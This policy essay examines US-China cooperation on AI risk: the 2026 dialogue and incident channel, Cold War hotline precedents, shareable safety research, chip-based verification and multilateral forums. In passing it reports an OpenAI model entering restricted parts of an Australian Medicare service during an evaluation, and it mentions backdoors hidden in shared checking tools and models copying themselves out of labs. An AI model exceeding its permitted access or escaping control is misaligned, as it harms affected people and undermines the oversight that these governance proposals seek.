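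Partners in joint development have no emergency to discuss, but they can benefit from pooling data. Suppose Kenya and India each have 50,000 photographs of diseased maize. If they label the photographs the same way and pool them, each can train software on 100,000 without taking more.

Two governments in a race can rarely agree on a limit, because neither knows what needs limiting. They could start by agreeing on what counts as a dangerous ability, or by trying each other's tests on old models that reveal few secrets. But better tests can do harm if they reassure governments that were being careful out of fear, as the game with two speeds showed. Such exchanges are therefore most useful for dangers that both governments probably underestimate.

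When states are in cautious separation, contact between them should take few resources and be easy to end. A yearly meeting of regulators creates no obligations, and if a use of AI that looked harmless turns out to be dangerous, the officials will at least know whom to call.

### A poor match in 2024

The first US-Chinese government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the Americans wanted joint precautions. Such measures require both governments to think the danger is severe, and Beijing did not yet think so. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which relies on four people who attended, reports that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese side dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic.

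The next formal round came 28 months later. The American election and change of president also contributed to the delay, so the mismatch explains only part of it.

It might have been better to begin with evidence that Chinese officials could check at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's. The article concludes that both countries are now concerned about the worst risks, and recommends that they start by discussing how to test for them.

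### The dialogue and the incident channel

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts from the September summit, which describe the AI dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical words. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". "SI" presumably means AI in general, since superintelligence does not yet exist.

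Both texts refer to a "next" exchange because one had already taken place. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, shortly before the summit. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (2026) reports that economic officials meeting in New York had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

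Starting the AI talks inside the trade talks had an advantage, since senior officials were already meeting regularly. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January.

What happened to the November round is unclear. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

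Bessent came back from Shenzhen with the promise about humans in military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting. There seems to have been no public report of a separate round since. Officials may have met quietly, counted the summit as the round, or missed the date.

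| Question | What officials have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | A "serious" incident involving a country's own models (Bessent) | A definition of "serious" |
| Who answers? | Nothing | The agencies and staff |
| How fast? | Promptly (Bessent) | A time limit |
| What happens after a message? | Nothing | A procedure |
| Will they exchange testing methods? | The United States expects to (Bessent) | Confirmation from China, whose public summary did not mention it |

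The two governments have therefore agreed that there should be a channel, but have settled little about how it should work. Most of the detail comes from one American official.

### What should trigger a message

The fullest public design is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It defines an AI incident as a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes gradual faults, and it leaves attacks that one government blames on the other to other channels.

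In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The event would probably fall outside this definition, because it didn't require an urgent, large-scale response.

But if the model had entered a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A message would help most in such a case. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, whose article EconoTimes cites, also warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two governments could add a second trigger for any unexplained entry by one country's AI into the other's important systems, even if the entry has done no damage.

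The choice of threshold is partly a practical matter. If developers reported every odd result, officials would soon stop reading the messages. If they reported only disasters, the channel might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the government's testing centre. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political crises tend to disrupt military contacts. Calls on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for responding to a program that can copy itself in minutes.

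A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the June intrusion until September. A fast channel between governments would not have shortened that delay. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but think the governments should set up the channel now and improve the reporting over time.

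### What the Cold War arrangements did

During the Cuban missile crisis, a message between Moscow and Washington could take about half a day to arrive and be ready to read. The hotline set up in 1963 cut this to minutes. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had time to think and nobody had to interpret a live conversation. Operators tested it every hour with harmless texts, such as passages from literature.

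The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. But the hotline could not settle disputes or ensure that leaders were honest. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he received a misleading reply and the troops stayed.

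The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, aiming guns and cutting across each other's paths, and a few had collided. The two governments banned mock attacks, agreed on signals, and had their navies meet every year to review recent incidents. Officers could settle most complaints without involving politicians, and the meetings continued through the worst tensions of the early 1980s.

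The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement failed when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The United States believed its ships had a right to pass through those waters and the Soviet Union did not. Rules about signals could not resolve this dispute.

These arrangements worked when both sides used them regularly and wanted to avoid the same accident. The US-Chinese record is worse. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. Beijing may have wanted to show anger, or its officials may not have known what they were allowed to say.

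Another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would copy the yearly naval reviews more closely. It recommends a standing body modelled on the talks about safety at sea that the American and Chinese militaries began in 1998. Through this body, the two countries would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review each incident afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last if they are regular, narrow, and useful to both sides.

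Regular meetings make a channel more likely to work when it is needed, but they don't protect it from a government that wants to punish the other. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024.

AI incidents also differ from those at sea because a captain can see the other ship, whereas a government may not know which country's model is inside its network, or whether a person sent it there. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* suggests that states will first have to agree on how to rank the possible causes of an AI crisis and the responses to it. Separately, the US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but China's one-page statement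 gave few details.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Governments could also cooperate on research that makes AI safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers in such cooperation. The work could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere. It could help a rival state more than one's own. It could expose secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers had to study. And a partner could use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

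They then judged four areas of research against these dangers:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Greater gain for the rival | Leaked secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (confirming claims about AI) | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the parties check only what they already know about | Possible, especially with inspectors or chip designs | Possible through backdoors in the checking tools |
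| Protocols (agreed procedures) | Very unlikely on established topics | Minimal | Avoidable with a careful choice of topics | No direct access to systems, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure (shared software or computing) | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on what each side connects | A serious concern, because many people can misuse shared computing |
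| Evaluations (tests of ability and safety) | Unlikely directly | Possible through methods that draw out a model's best performance | Likely for topics such as cyberattacks | Small for shared questions, larger for joint testing |

Verification and protocols rated best. To verify a claim, a state only has to check something it has already been told, whereas an evaluation is meant to discover something new, which may be valuable to a rival. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. Such a method makes a test more accurate but can also make the model more useful.

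Protocols do well because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. They include a common definition of an AI incident, which the new channel badly needs. They also include standards for protecting model weights from theft, as long as each side keeps its own security arrangements private.

Governments could reconcile this ranking with the Carnegie Endowment's advice to begin with testing for extreme risks by sharing only part of the work. They could agree on how many attempts a model should get at a task and how to record its answers, without sharing the most dangerous questions. Each could then test its own models and compare the general results, but neither could check the other's figures.

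The ratings are informed judgments, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest topic could also be one of the least useful. They do not advise against evaluations, which might still deserve priority if the danger is urgent enough.

The United States and the Soviet Union set precedents for careful sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic idea of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking the limit on underground tests in a treaty they had signed in 1974. The treaty came into force only in 1990.

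### Fears of leaks and delay

Even an incident notice can reveal sensitive information. If Washington tells Beijing that a model has copied itself out of a laboratory, Beijing learns that the model can do this. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and make them voluntary, which protects secrets but lets a government stay silent about the incidents that embarrass it most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks the two sides could start with small exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even those.

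Others worry that talks will slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. In May, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Washington did not want to stifle innovation (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but, for the same reason, was reluctant to add guardrails. This worry is a reasonable objection to a limit on training, especially one that China could evade, but a weak objection to the incident channel, which doesn't require anyone to slow down.

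China might also demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, because then neither has a reason to use the channel as leverage. They see signs of such concern in Beijing, which included AI security incidents in its 2025 national emergency plan alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

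The opposite complaint is that easy measures become an excuse for putting off hard ones. In May, Bessent promised a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. The September announcements of the dialogue and channel did not mention the protocol. Officials can use a channel to warn China that a stolen model is circulating, but by then it may be too late to stop people copying it.

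### Checking an AI agreement

A limit on training would need better verification than an incident channel does. The main proposals are to check where chips are, what they have been used for, or what a finished model is like.

To check a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The method also works only if the secret key that identifies the chip stays inside it. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave the key in Singapore and send the chip elsewhere.

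Checking what chips have done is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full training record. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the declared training to see whether it produces matching fingerprints.

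The chance that such a sample catches a secret training run is:

chance = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Here c is the share of chips used in the secret run and n is the number inspected. If a site has 100,000 chips and the run used 1,000 of them, c is 1 percent, and inspecting 300 chips gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If the run used only 100 chips, the chance drops to 26 percent, so the method suits limits on very large training runs. It is useless at a site nobody knows about, so someone would have to track where chips go after they leave the factory.

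| Method | What it could confirm | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data centre exists, and its rough size | In use, but imprecise |
| Timed replies | A chip is not in a forbidden country | Nvidia disclosed optional location software in December 2025 |
| Fingerprints and training records | A developer trained a model as declared | Researchers have tested parts of the method |
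| Tamper-resistant hardware | Nobody has altered the chip's records | Early proposals and prototypes |
| Mathematical proof of safe behaviour | A system always meets a stated requirement | Works for some software, far from ready for large language models |

Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had a range whose top was almost four times the bottom. An estimate with that range can distinguish a giant site from a medium one, but it isn't precise enough to enforce an exact limit. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described hardware verification as nascent, and none of the US-Chinese AI agreements announced since then is known to use it.

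Inspections can also reveal too much, and a partner that helps build a checking tool could hide a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Governments could begin this work before they agree on any limit. If they wait until they want a treaty, they may have to choose between signing one they can't check and delaying it for several years while the tools are built.

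### What wider forums can do

An agreement between two countries leaves out everyone else who could cause an AI accident or suffer from one. Larger forums include more of these parties but usually have less power over what their members do.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Almost every state | Assess the evidence, hear poorer countries and negotiate a treaty | It has no inspectors for AI, and Washington opposes global rules |
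| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies at its launch | Get developers to share alerts and accept some outside testing | No deadlines or common limits on risk |
| China's proposed organisation | States that choose to join | Spread common standards and give poorer countries access to technology | The United States has little reason to join a body designed by its rival |

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel can present the evidence to every government, which may help to make risks easier to identify, but it cannot order anyone to act. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants to go further. On 23 November he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). That is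 very little time, given that talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have still not produced a treaty.

The Paris Call of 9 November is smaller, and more practical because its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which control many of the systems it covers. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate". Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

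China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Its main purpose looks like positive cooperation in Qi's terms, since it would help countries develop and use AI. It could be valuable to governments that cannot afford their own frontier models, but it would be a poor place for the United States and China to warn each other about dangerous models.

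The two presidents repeated their disagreement about such bodies in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi, who in July had called for shared rules and technical standards for all countries, urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Trump's objection makes a binding global agreement unlikely for now, but doesn't rule out a narrow bilateral channel like the one he accepted in September.

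That channel would still miss many incidents. The Medicare intrusion involved an American company and an Australian government service, so no message between the US and China would have warned the people affected. The alerts promised in the Paris Call might cover a similar future incident, because OpenAI has signed it, but only if the company considers the incident serious enough to report.
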